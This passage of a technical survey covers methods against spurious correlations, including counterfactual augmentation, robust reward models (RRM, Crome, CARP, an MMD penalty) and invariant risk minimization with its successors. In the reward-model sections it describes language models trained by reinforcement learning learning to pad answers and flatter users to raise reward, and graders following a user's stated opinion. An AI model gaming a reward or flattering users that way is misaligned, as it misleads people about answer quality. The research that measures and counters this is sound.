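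1. Take a training image and choose a target label other than its own.
2. Use an image generator, guided by the classifier, to change the image slightly until the classifier predicts the target.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.

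(In their description of the method, Bender and colleagues also add the edits that did change the true class, with the new label. Their pseudocode leaves these out.)

One of their datasets contains 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries. A follicle counts as "growing" if it has at least one inner granulosa cell, and otherwise as "primordial". Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so the rule "large means growing" is right for 82% of the images. At first, the generator changed the classifier's prediction by changing the follicle's size. A pathologist shown an enlarged primordial follicle can say that it is still primordial, even without suspecting that the classifier relies on size. After the classifier was trained on such cases, the generator had to change the inner cells to change the prediction, and the classifier's average accuracy over the four groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

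The teacher therefore judges what is irrelevant one image at a time, and nobody has to name the spurious feature in advance or label the groups. The method also works when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, because the generator creates the missing groups. Reweighting can't help in that case because there are no exceptions to upweight.

There is little evidence, however, that human teachers help. In most of the experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a developer who had such a model could use it instead. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on synthetic images of a square on a background, where the task is to judge the square's brightness. The human teacher helped, while a teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier to chance, so the benefit comes from the judgements and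 not from the extra images.

Even a good teacher needs a good generator, because the teacher can only reject changes that the generator proposes. On tissue images from several hospitals, the full method raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. When any of three older generators replaced the method's own, accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell.

Deciding when to stop is also difficult, because validation data from the same source contain the same spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues instead use the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This measure depends on the teacher's judgment. A teacher who also believed that size determines the class would accept the resized follicles, and the pseudocode would then add nothing to the training data to correct the classifier.

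### How length and flattery enter a reward model

A reward model is a model that scores answers, and developers use it to train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model r learns to predict their choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a person prefers answer A₁ to answer A₂ for prompt q is

P(A₁ preferred) = σ(r(q, A₁) − r(q, A₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

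Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices probable. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make a language model produce answers with high rewards, or samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Length can become a spurious feature in a reward model in two ways. Better answers may happen to be longer in the training data, a correlation that fails elsewhere. The people who compare answers may also prefer longer ones. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the reward model minimizes its loss by scoring the longer one ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. In this case the error is in the labels, which the model has learned correctly. Formatting and flattery can become spurious features in the same ways. Reinforcement learning makes these problems worse because it reinforces whatever raises the reward, and padding an answer is easier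 than improving it.

### Shuffled answers and rewritten answers

RRM (robust reward model), a method from Tianqi Liu and colleagues, moves answers between prompts instead of editing their text. The reward model is trained to prefer an answer written for the prompt over one taken from another prompt, however long or well formatted the other answer is, and to treat two answers taken from other prompts as tied. The loss on a tie is smallest when both rewards are equal. Since the tied answers can differ in length and style while neither addresses the prompt, training on ties pushes the reward model to ignore those differences.

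RRM treats as irrelevant any quality that an answer keeps when it is moved to another prompt, so nobody needs to list such qualities. But shuffling answers between prompts does little to help a reward model compare two answers that are both on topic. For example, an incorrect answer with sources and a correct answer without them fit the prompt equally well, and only the original human choices can separate them. A flexible reward model could also learn to give every answer moved from another prompt the same low score and still reward length in the others.

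*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds edits to the core features. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and then to rewrite an answer so that one attribute improves or worsens. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

Rewriting one attribute of an answer often changes others, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also places the same pair of answers under an unrelated question and labels it a tie, because neither clarity nor length makes an answer better if it doesn't address the question. It does the same with pairs from the original data. Crome never edits the irrelevant attributes directly. Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrasing answers to vary their style, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. On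 RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the unrelated questions worked best, and every version with ties beat rewriting alone.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized setting, the error depends mainly on the number of core attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. This would be a strong reason to edit core features, but the proof assumes that changing a core attribute never changes a spurious one. An edit that makes an answer clearer but also longer violates this assumption.

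Any attribute the language model leaves off its list of core attributes counts as irrelevant by default. If it omits one that matters, the reward model learns nothing about that attribute from the rewritten pairs. The choice of language model seems to matter somewhat. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome raised the RewardBench score of one kind of reward model from 81.2% to 87.8%. With the open model Gemma-3-27B, the score rose from 80.6% to 85.2%. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that the method does more than pass on the stronger model's knowledge.

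### A penalty on a named attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, leave the data alone and change the objective. The user names an attribute such as length and sorts the answers into bins by its value. Training then minimizes

preference loss + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′)

where Pₘ is the distribution of rewards in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. If short and long answers receive the same distribution of rewards, the penalty is zero. This is the plain independence condition that Veitch and colleagues derived from counterfactual invariance. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which holds the label fixed.

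Wang and colleagues tested it on flattery, using comparisons in which the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The plain penalty reduced that share to 63%, and the penalty with the label held fixed reduced it to 20%.

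This order follows from the previous section's argument about the perfect grader, because answers with the phrase really are better in these data. But the order reversed on film reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as the music. Average accuracy on reviews without the concept was 74% with an ordinary reward model, 88% with the plain penalty, and 61% with the label held fixed, so the wrong version of the penalty can be worse than none.

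The user decides what is irrelevant here, and must name it and measure it in every answer. Wang and colleagues say their method separates "true" causality from spurious relationships, and acknowledge in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes.

### Recovering the prompt from the answer

A newer method, CARP, needs neither a named attribute nor rewritten training pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat an answer as the sum of a part that comes from the prompt's intention and a part that does not, such as padding or flattery. CARP trains a decoder on four answers to each of 20,000 prompts to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. The answers to one prompt vary in style but share its intention, so style helps little with the reconstruction.

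The squared error s of the reconstruction is small when an answer reflects its prompt well. CARP adds it to the loss for each preferred answer A₁ and rejected answer A₂:

−log σ(r(q, A₁) − r(q, A₂) + k(s₁ − s₂))

The reward that minimizes this loss is the ordinary reward minus k times s, so the harder it is for the decoder to recover the prompt from an answer, the more reward the answer loses.

Lu and colleagues compared answers with rewrites that were longer or more flattering, and the original had the smaller error in 87.7% of cases. Preferred answers had a smaller error than rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. They take this to mean that the error adds information that human preferences do not contain. It also means the error is almost no help in judging which answer is better, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a false answer on the right topic can still have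 a small error.

CARP assumes that anything in a response that does not help recover the prompt is irrelevant. This works badly for harmful requests, because the right answer is a refusal, which reflects little of the prompt. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term for roughly the most extreme 7% of training pairs. Accuracy on safety comparisons still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger of their two reward models.

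These are average RewardBench scores (in percent) for Bradley–Terry reward models. Wang and colleagues report no RewardBench scores for their penalty.

| Base model | Experiments by | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Srivastava and colleagues | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Srivastava and colleagues | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Lu and colleagues | 83.1 | 84.4 | – | 85.4 |
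| Gemma-2-2B | Lu and colleagues | 75.5 | 75.5 | – | 76.6 |

Only scores within a row are comparable, because the two groups used different training data. The ordinary 2B model scored ten points higher in one group's experiments than in the other's, a larger difference than any method's gain. CARP's lead over RRM is also fragile. Lu and colleagues had to modify RRM to fit their training set-up. If the average weights each category by its number of comparisons, RRM beats CARP on the 2B model by 75.5% to 74.5%.

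### Editing at test time

All of these methods require training. Matton and colleagues avoid it by averaging a model's predictions over edited copies of each incoming text, as the previous section described. How to weight the copies turns out to be a hard question. If xₛ is the copy of text x with the feature set to s, and M is the trained model, the prediction is

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(xₛ)

The best weight wₛ(x) is the probability, in the training data, that a text with this core content has the value s.

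Suppose a model has learned the statistics of the thousand answers, and the content of a new answer makes it 80% likely to be good. Sources are 19 times as common among good answers as among bad ones, so the model multiplies the odds by 19 if the answer has sources and divides them by 19 if it doesn't. It gives 98.7% for the copy with sources and 17.4% for the copy without them. Averaging the two estimates equally gives 58%. In the training data, an answer with this content has sources with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and weighting the estimates by 0.77 and 0.23 gives the correct 80%.

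The user sees only the two predictions, and other training data could have produced the same pair. If 99% of good answers and 21.5% of bad ones had sources, then for an answer whose content makes it 94% likely to be good, the model would also predict 98.7% with sources and 17.4% without. Unlabelled test data are not enough, in general, to tell the two cases apart.

Equal weights are still useful because, as Matton and colleagues prove, any fixed weights rank texts in the same order as the best weights do, although the probabilities are inaccurate. They also try weighting each copy by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This recovers the best weights if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the edits are all equally natural. Their final procedure weights the copies this way only if the spurious feature strongly affects the predictions and two further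 checks show no sign that these conditions fail. Otherwise it uses equal weights, which are close to optimal when the feature has little effect.

In one experiment, six language models graded solutions to mathematics problems, each followed by a user's opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". The opinion was strongly correlated with the label during fine-tuning, and the correlation was reversed at test time. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one (chance is 0.5). When the models had learned to predict the whole text, AUROC was 0.06 without edits, 0.73 with the full procedure, and 0.69 with fine-tuning on balanced data. When they had learned to predict only the label, the corresponding figures were 0.08, 0.68 and 0.79.

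Models with no fine-tuning scored 0.11 on the same test, so they were already following the user's opinion. Averaging over the edited copies raised their score to 0.61. The gain without fine-tuning was much smaller, from 0.76 to 0.79, for telling attorneys from paralegals in biographies, where gender was the spurious feature.

The user must decide what is irrelevant before any text can be edited. This was easy in the grading experiment because Matton and colleagues had inserted the opinions themselves.

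## Invariant risk minimization and its successors

Most of the methods described so far need someone to name the spurious feature, edit it, or judge whether an edit changed the correct label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs only data sorted into environments, for example by hospital or by website. IRM treats a feature as spurious if its link to the label differs between environments, even if nobody has noticed the feature.

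### From causal prediction to IRM

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. This earlier method assumes that environments may differ in many ways, but the label always arises from its direct causes in the same way. For every subset of the variables, it fits a separate regression in each environment. It then looks for a subset whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment.

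Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with three variables, in which x₁ causes the label y and y causes x₂:

x₁ = u₁,  y = x₁ + u₂,  x₂ = y + u₃

The u terms are independent noise. The first two have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the third always has variance 1. Least squares gives these weights:

| Variables used | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 |
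|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on x₁ has the same weight in both environments. A model trained on the pooled data in the ordinary way relies mostly on x₂, which is nearly a copy of y, so its error can grow without limit if something later changes x₂ without changing y.

Invariant causal prediction fails to find the right answer here because the errors of the regression on x₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Its search time also grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method requires variables that could sensibly be causes, and a single pixel could not be one.

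IRM drops the demand on the errors and keeps the demand that the best predictor be the same everywhere. It also learns its features instead of choosing among given ones. Let Φ turn an input into features, let w be a classifier on those features, and let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. The objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)
subject to: for every environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower Rᵉ than w

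This is a bilevel problem, because each constraint contains its own minimization. For the usual losses, the constraints mean that the expected label given the features, E[y | Φ(x) = h], is the same in every environment where the value h occurs.

### Answers from two websites

Suppose the labelled answers come from two websites. On each site, half the answers are labelled good and half bad, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Correctness then agrees with the label 90% of the time on both sites. Citing sources agrees with the label 95% of the time on the first site and 85% on the second. Suppose also that, among answers with the same label, whether an answer is correct is independent of whether it cites sources.

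If a feature coded as +1 or −1 agrees with the label with probability p, its best weight in a logistic classifier is the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Feature | Best weight, first site | Best weight, second site |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Sourcing | 2.94 | 1.73 |

No single weight on sourcing works best for both sites, so the invariant risk minimization (IRM) constraint excludes it. The constraint allows correctness because the same weight works best for both. The developer only had to label each answer with the site it came from.

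ERM pools the sites, where sourcing agrees with the label 90% of the time overall, and gives correctness and sourcing the same weight, 2.20. These weights cancel when a correct answer has no sources, so the model favors neither label. On a third site, where sourcing agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the model would match 50% of the labels, while correctness alone would match 90%.

The example works only if labellers make errors at the same rate on both sites. If 20% of the labels on the second site were wrong, correctness would need a weight of 1.39 there, and IRM would drop it too. A weak supervisor whose error rate varies between environments can therefore cause IRM to drop the core feature.

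### The gradient penalty

Solving the bilevel problem directly is impractical for a neural network, because checking each candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and call the result IRMv1.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and each environment's best classifier, behaves badly near the solution. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier's weight on that feature grows to offset the shrinking, so the distance grows without bound just before the feature disappears.

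IRMv1 uses the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w instead. With a convex loss, this gradient is zero exactly when w is optimal in that environment. One loophole remains, since multiplying the features by a small number and dividing w by the same number shrinks the gradient without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ output the prediction itself. They prove that this loses nothing when the predictor is linear. The objective becomes

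minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

In the answers example, a model might use sourcing alone, with weight β. Its gradient on a site where sourcing agrees with the label at rate p is β(σ(β) − p), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 2.20, the gradient is −0.11 on the first site and +0.11 on the second. ERM adds the two gradients, which gives zero, so the weight stays at 2.20. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they cannot cancel. A model that uses correctness alone with weight 2.20 has a gradient of zero on both sites.

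Which model scores better depends on the weight λ. The ERM model that uses both features has a total loss of 0.36 over the two sites, and its squared gradients sum to only 0.0012. The model that uses correctness alone has a loss of 0.65, so it scores better only if λ is above about 250. A developer who does not know which feature is spurious has no obvious way to find that threshold.

### Colored MNIST

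The standard test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are flipped at random. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Colour is therefore the better predictor in training, but the log-odds that it agrees with the label change from 1.39 in the first training environment to 2.20 in the second, while those for the digit are 1.10 in both.

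| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 performs nearly as well as a model that never saw the colours. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by performance in the test environment, and did not do this for ERM. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss and random settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. However, when they chose among the IRMv1 runs by the training objective, the selected model had a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero.

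### Too few environments

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows why the number of environments relative to the number of spurious features matters. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1. The core features have mean yμ_c in every environment, while the spurious features have mean yμₑ, which depends on the environment. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the input is a linear mixture of the features.

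If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, the IRM solution uses only core features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are as many or fewer, and the means μₑ are linearly independent, the solution always uses spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues had shown that IRM works with enough environments, but the number they required could grow with the dimension of the whole input, and they had no result for fewer environments.

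IRM can accept a sum of two spurious features as invariant even when it would reject each one alone. Suppose good answers tend to have both more sources and more words. Each feature has noise of variance 1, and the means are 0.8y for sources and 0.4y for length on the first site, and swapped on the second. Each feature then needs a weight of 1.6 on one site and 0.8 on the other, so neither is invariant. But their sum has mean 1.2y and variance 2 on both sites, so it needs a weight of 1.2 on each. IRM therefore accepts the sum as invariant, and it selects correctness combined with the sum over correctness alone because the combination predicts better. If a third site had means of 0.2y for both features, the sum would need a different weight there, and IRM would reject it.

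Real data may have hundreds of spurious dimensions but come from only a handful of hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses no core features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the correct predictor if the spurious features are predictive enough.

When the input is a nonlinear mixture, more environments may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that draws a ball around each training environment's typical spurious features, large enough to contain almost all of its examples. The predictor uses only core features inside the balls and, like ERM, all features outside them. With many spurious dimensions, so few training examples fall outside the balls that the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a new environment far from the old ones, nearly every example falls outside. If the spurious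 correlations also reverse strongly enough there, the error rate exceeds roughly 97.5%.

This proof shows that such a strange predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Still, a low penalty on the training environments is no guarantee for a new environment that differs much from them, which is the case IRM was meant for.

### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that needs only two binary features and persists with unlimited data. Translated to the answers, 10% of labels are again wrong, and sourcing agrees with the label 80% of the time on one site and 75% on the other. With squared loss, three training objectives give the following outputs:

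| | ERM | Full IRM constraint | IRMv1 with λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sourced | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Correct, unsourced | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Incorrect, sourced | −0.45 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| Incorrect, unsourced | −0.94 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| Loss where sourcing agrees 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss where sourcing agrees 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss where sourcing agrees 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

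IRMv1 relies on sourcing more than ERM does, and does worse when the link between sourcing and the label reverses, because it checks only whether multiplying all outputs by a common factor would lower the loss. On the first site, correct sourced answers have an average label of 0.95, so IRMv1's output of 0.96 is slightly too high. Correct unsourced answers have an average label of 0.38, so its output of 0.29 is clearly too low. A larger factor would improve the second output and worsen the first, and the two effects cancel exactly. They also cancel on the other site. The full constraint compares each output with the average label for that kind of answer, so it would catch both errors.

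Adding sites does not help if sourcing agrees with the label more than 72% of the time on every site. The sites with 95% and 85% agreement lead to the same outputs under squared loss, although IRMv1 does improve on ERM in that case (when agreement falls to 10%, its loss is 0.38, against 0.59 for ERM). In a version of Colored MNIST with the 80% and 75% rates, real networks trained with IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally badly.

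Sampling noise creates a different problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which exact invariance finds the right predictor, and changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. No useful predictor was then exactly invariant, and the strict version of IRMv1 returned zero for every input. A moderate λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose λ.

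Even with the right set of invariant predictors, IRM can choose a bad one. In another of their examples, either of two features gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor can use both. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

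### Repairs to the objective

Researchers have proposed many successors to IRM, and each responds to a particular weakness.

V-REx, from Krueger and colleagues (2020), compares losses instead of gradients. It minimizes

Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᴱ)

On the first pair of websites, sourcing alone gives losses of 0.22 and 0.43, while correctness gives 0.33 on both, so the variance term favours correctness. It also penalizes the outputs that IRMv1 wrongly accepted in the two-feature example, because their losses differ between sites. But requiring equal losses is stricter than requiring the same best classifier in every environment. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the right predictor has an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and V-REx would penalize it for noise that no predictor can remove.

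*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) avoids both the bilevel problem and the fixed w. Each environment gets its own classifier, trained to lower the loss in that environment alone, and the model predicts with their average. The goal of training is an equilibrium, where changing any one classifier cannot lower the loss in its own environment. If each classifier is flexible enough to move the average anywhere, the average at equilibrium is optimal in every environment, as the IRM constraint requires.

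Information-bottleneck IRM (Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where labels contain no errors. In that case, a rule that combines correctness with a little sourcing can classify every training answer correctly on every site, so requiring invariance doesn't remove sourcing. The method adds a penalty on the information in the features, in practice their variance, to remove information that isn't needed for prediction.

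IRMv1 and V-REx each reduce an environment to a single number, which different predictors can match by accident. Fishr, from Ramé and colleagues, instead compares a vector vₑ, the variance of the per-example loss gradients within each environment. It penalizes the average of ‖vₑ − v̄‖², where v̄ is the mean of vₑ over environments. Pareto IRM, from Chen and colleagues, addresses the choice of λ by treating the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as separate objectives and adjusting the balance between them during training.

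The most direct answer to the two-feature example comes from Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. Write o for the model's output. With squared loss, IRMv1 requires Eₑ[oy] = Eₑ[o²] in each environment. Both sides can change between environments, so the equation doesn't force anything to stay the same. Their method, MRI, instead holds the average output given the label constant across environments. Its practical version requires only that

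E₁[oy] = E₂[oy]

For the first pair of websites, let o = w₁c + w₂s, where c is correctness and s is sourcing. The condition is 0.8w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 0.8w₁ + 0.7w₂, so w₂ must be zero. In linear problems, the constraint is linear and the solution is unique, whereas IRMv1 can have several local solutions. MRI still needs more environments than spurious dimensions.

Huh and Baidya compared the methods on Colored MNIST, on a variant with 10% label noise, and on images of two overlaid wave patterns in which only the coarse one is a core feature. They enforced each constraint in two ways: with a simple penalty, and with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a term that builds up as long as the constraint is violated. These are the test accuracies in percent:

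| Training method | Wave patterns | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| IRMv1, simple penalty | 52 | 23 | 52 |
| MRI, simple penalty | 85 | 63 | 86 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 77 | 66 | 91 |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 86 | 65 | 90 |
| ERM with the spurious correlation removed | 86 | 74 | 94 |

Much of IRMv1's poor performance came from the optimizer. With the better optimizer, it matches MRI's accuracy on both digit tasks. Its test loss is still higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.29 for MRI and 0.24 with the correlation removed (last column). Accuracy can miss this difference because a model can rely somewhat on colour without changing which side of the threshold a digit falls on.

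To achieve this, MRI relies on the stronger assumption that label proportions and the distribution of core features are the same in every environment. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, two sets of ordinary photographs whose environments overlap little, neither MRI nor IRMv1 improved significantly on ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that their failure results extend to V-REx and similar objectives, so a better penalty does not by itself compensate for missing environments.

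### Three ways a spurious correlation arises in text

The most thorough recent test on text is more favourable to IRM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) kept DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using either ERM or IRMv1. Any difference between the two classifiers therefore comes from the training objective.

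The experiments used three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, identifying the topic of a news article (AG News), and deciding whether a plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance (IMDB). For each task, a spurious correlation was created in three ways.

In the first setup, the label determined the spurious feature. The researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of", and the inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted word, and the word tracked that cause with a 1% or 10% error rate. In the third, the researchers inserted no words and instead selected texts so that an existing property, such as length or star rating, matched the label in 70% or 90% of cases. Each test set completely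 reversed the correlation.

| Origin of the correlation | Task | Like training: ERM | Like training: IRMv1 | Reversed: ERM | Reversed: IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Common cause | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
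| Common cause | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In all nine settings, IRMv1 gained accuracy under the reversed correlation, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. In another experiment, a small difference in correlation between the environments was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the spurious feature, and larger differences tended to help more.

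The results for the common cause are less secure than the others. In an appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues search over values of λ and average the results over several strengths of the correlation. ERM has higher out-of-distribution accuracy than the best IRMv1 model in all 12 settings with a common cause, by about 1 to 3 points, although they write that IRMv1 always wins. They also used this search to choose λ = 100 for the main experiments, so they chose it by out-of-distribution accuracy, which a developer facing an unknown environment could not do.

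Grunenwald and colleagues then studied a naturally occurring correlation in Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies in which gender predicts profession. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and drew two training environments, in which 99% and 80% of the biographies had the typical gender for their profession. The test set contained only biographies with the atypical gender. Over ten pairs, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1.

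The gain was larger when the biographies of the two professions were similar (28.3% to 72.3%) than when they were not (58.4% to 85.3%), since gender adds less to the prediction when the professions are easy to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

The last experiment used a spurious feature that DistilBERT already had some information about. In 5% of film reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler's, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

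| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name fits the review | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRMv1 made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but less accurate overall. A weaker penalty, with λ = 10, kept overall accuracy at 74.5% but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity. The strong penalty also overshot in positive reviews, where replacing a name with Adam Sandler's now raised accuracy by 5 points. In negative reviews, replacing a name with Morgan Freeman's still lowered accuracy by 15 points. Averaging the two effects makes the classifier look nearly invariant to the names, although it isn't for either class.

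### Why constructed environments flatter the method

In most of these experiments, the researchers built the environments by varying one known spurious feature and keeping the rest the same. That gives two environments for roughly one spurious dimension, which is enough to meet Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. Two real websites would differ in subject, style, length and readership, and some of those differences might affect what makes an answer good.

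Building environments this way also uses knowledge that IRM was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who can sort biographies by how well gender fits profession already has the group labels and could balance the groups instead. The evidence for IRM is much weaker with natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), who found that in natural language inference IRM helped little when the environments were MNLI genres, and more when the researchers built environments around a known spurious feature. On DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of tests with mostly natural environments, IRM has shown no consistent advantage over ERM.

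Label noise helps IRM in these comparisons too. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the experiments with inserted words that correlate with the label, and 25% in Bias in Bios, so that the core features would not dominate. In their search over λ on AG News with such words, ERM had higher out-of-distribution accuracy than IRMv1 with λ = 100 when there was no label noise (80.7% against 73.3%). With 25% noise, ERM's accuracy was 30.9% and IRMv1's was 80.5%.

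The proportions of the labels were also the same in every environment. When the label causes the text, as a film's genre shapes its description, a change in those proportions changes the best classifier even if the core features are distributed as before within each label. If thrillers made up 80% of the films in one environment and 50% in another, the best classifier for the first would add ln 4 = 1.39 to the log-odds of "thriller" for every description, an adjustment that a strict invariance constraint forbids.

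### What it costs to discard domain information

The last point suggests a broader objection, that a model may do better by using the environment than by ignoring it. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study the case in which the same input has different likely labels in different environments, for example because annotators disagree about what is offensive. They compare the best predictor that sees only the input x with the best one that also sees some description m of the environment, such as the annotator's age. If γ(x, m) is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, then

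E[γ · 1(the predictors disagree)] ≤ (error without m) − (error with m) ≤ P(the predictors disagree)

The crowd and the experts who judged cited answers might be such a case. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, the crowd prefers the one with more citations 70% of the time and the experts prefer the one with fewer 70% of the time. If each group casts half the votes, a model that takes the voter's group as an input is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 50% without it. Here γ is 0.4 and the two predictors disagree on half the votes, so the lower bound of 0.2 is exact. IRM would ignore citations and so have the 50% error rate.

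Whether that is a loss depends on what the labels are for. On the first of the two original websites, a model given the site's identity would predict from sourcing and match 95% of the labels, while a model using correctness alone would match 90%. But 10% of those labels are wrong, and the extra matches come from reproducing the labellers' mistakes. In judging whether answers are actually correct, the model using sourcing would be right 86% of the time and the model using correctness would always be right. Domain information helps a model predict each environment's labels, but matching those labels can be the wrong goal for a student trained by a weak supervisor.

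In medical imaging, where the labels are more trustworthy, the objection has more force. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, prove a limit on any model that uses only stable features X_s, whose relation to the label Y is the same everywhere. If the unstable features X_u carry any further information about the label in environment e, then

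Hₑ(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the label. The left side belongs to the best predictor for that particular environment, which nobody has for a hospital that supplied no training data. The inequality shows that useful information is there, not that a model can safely use it in a new place.

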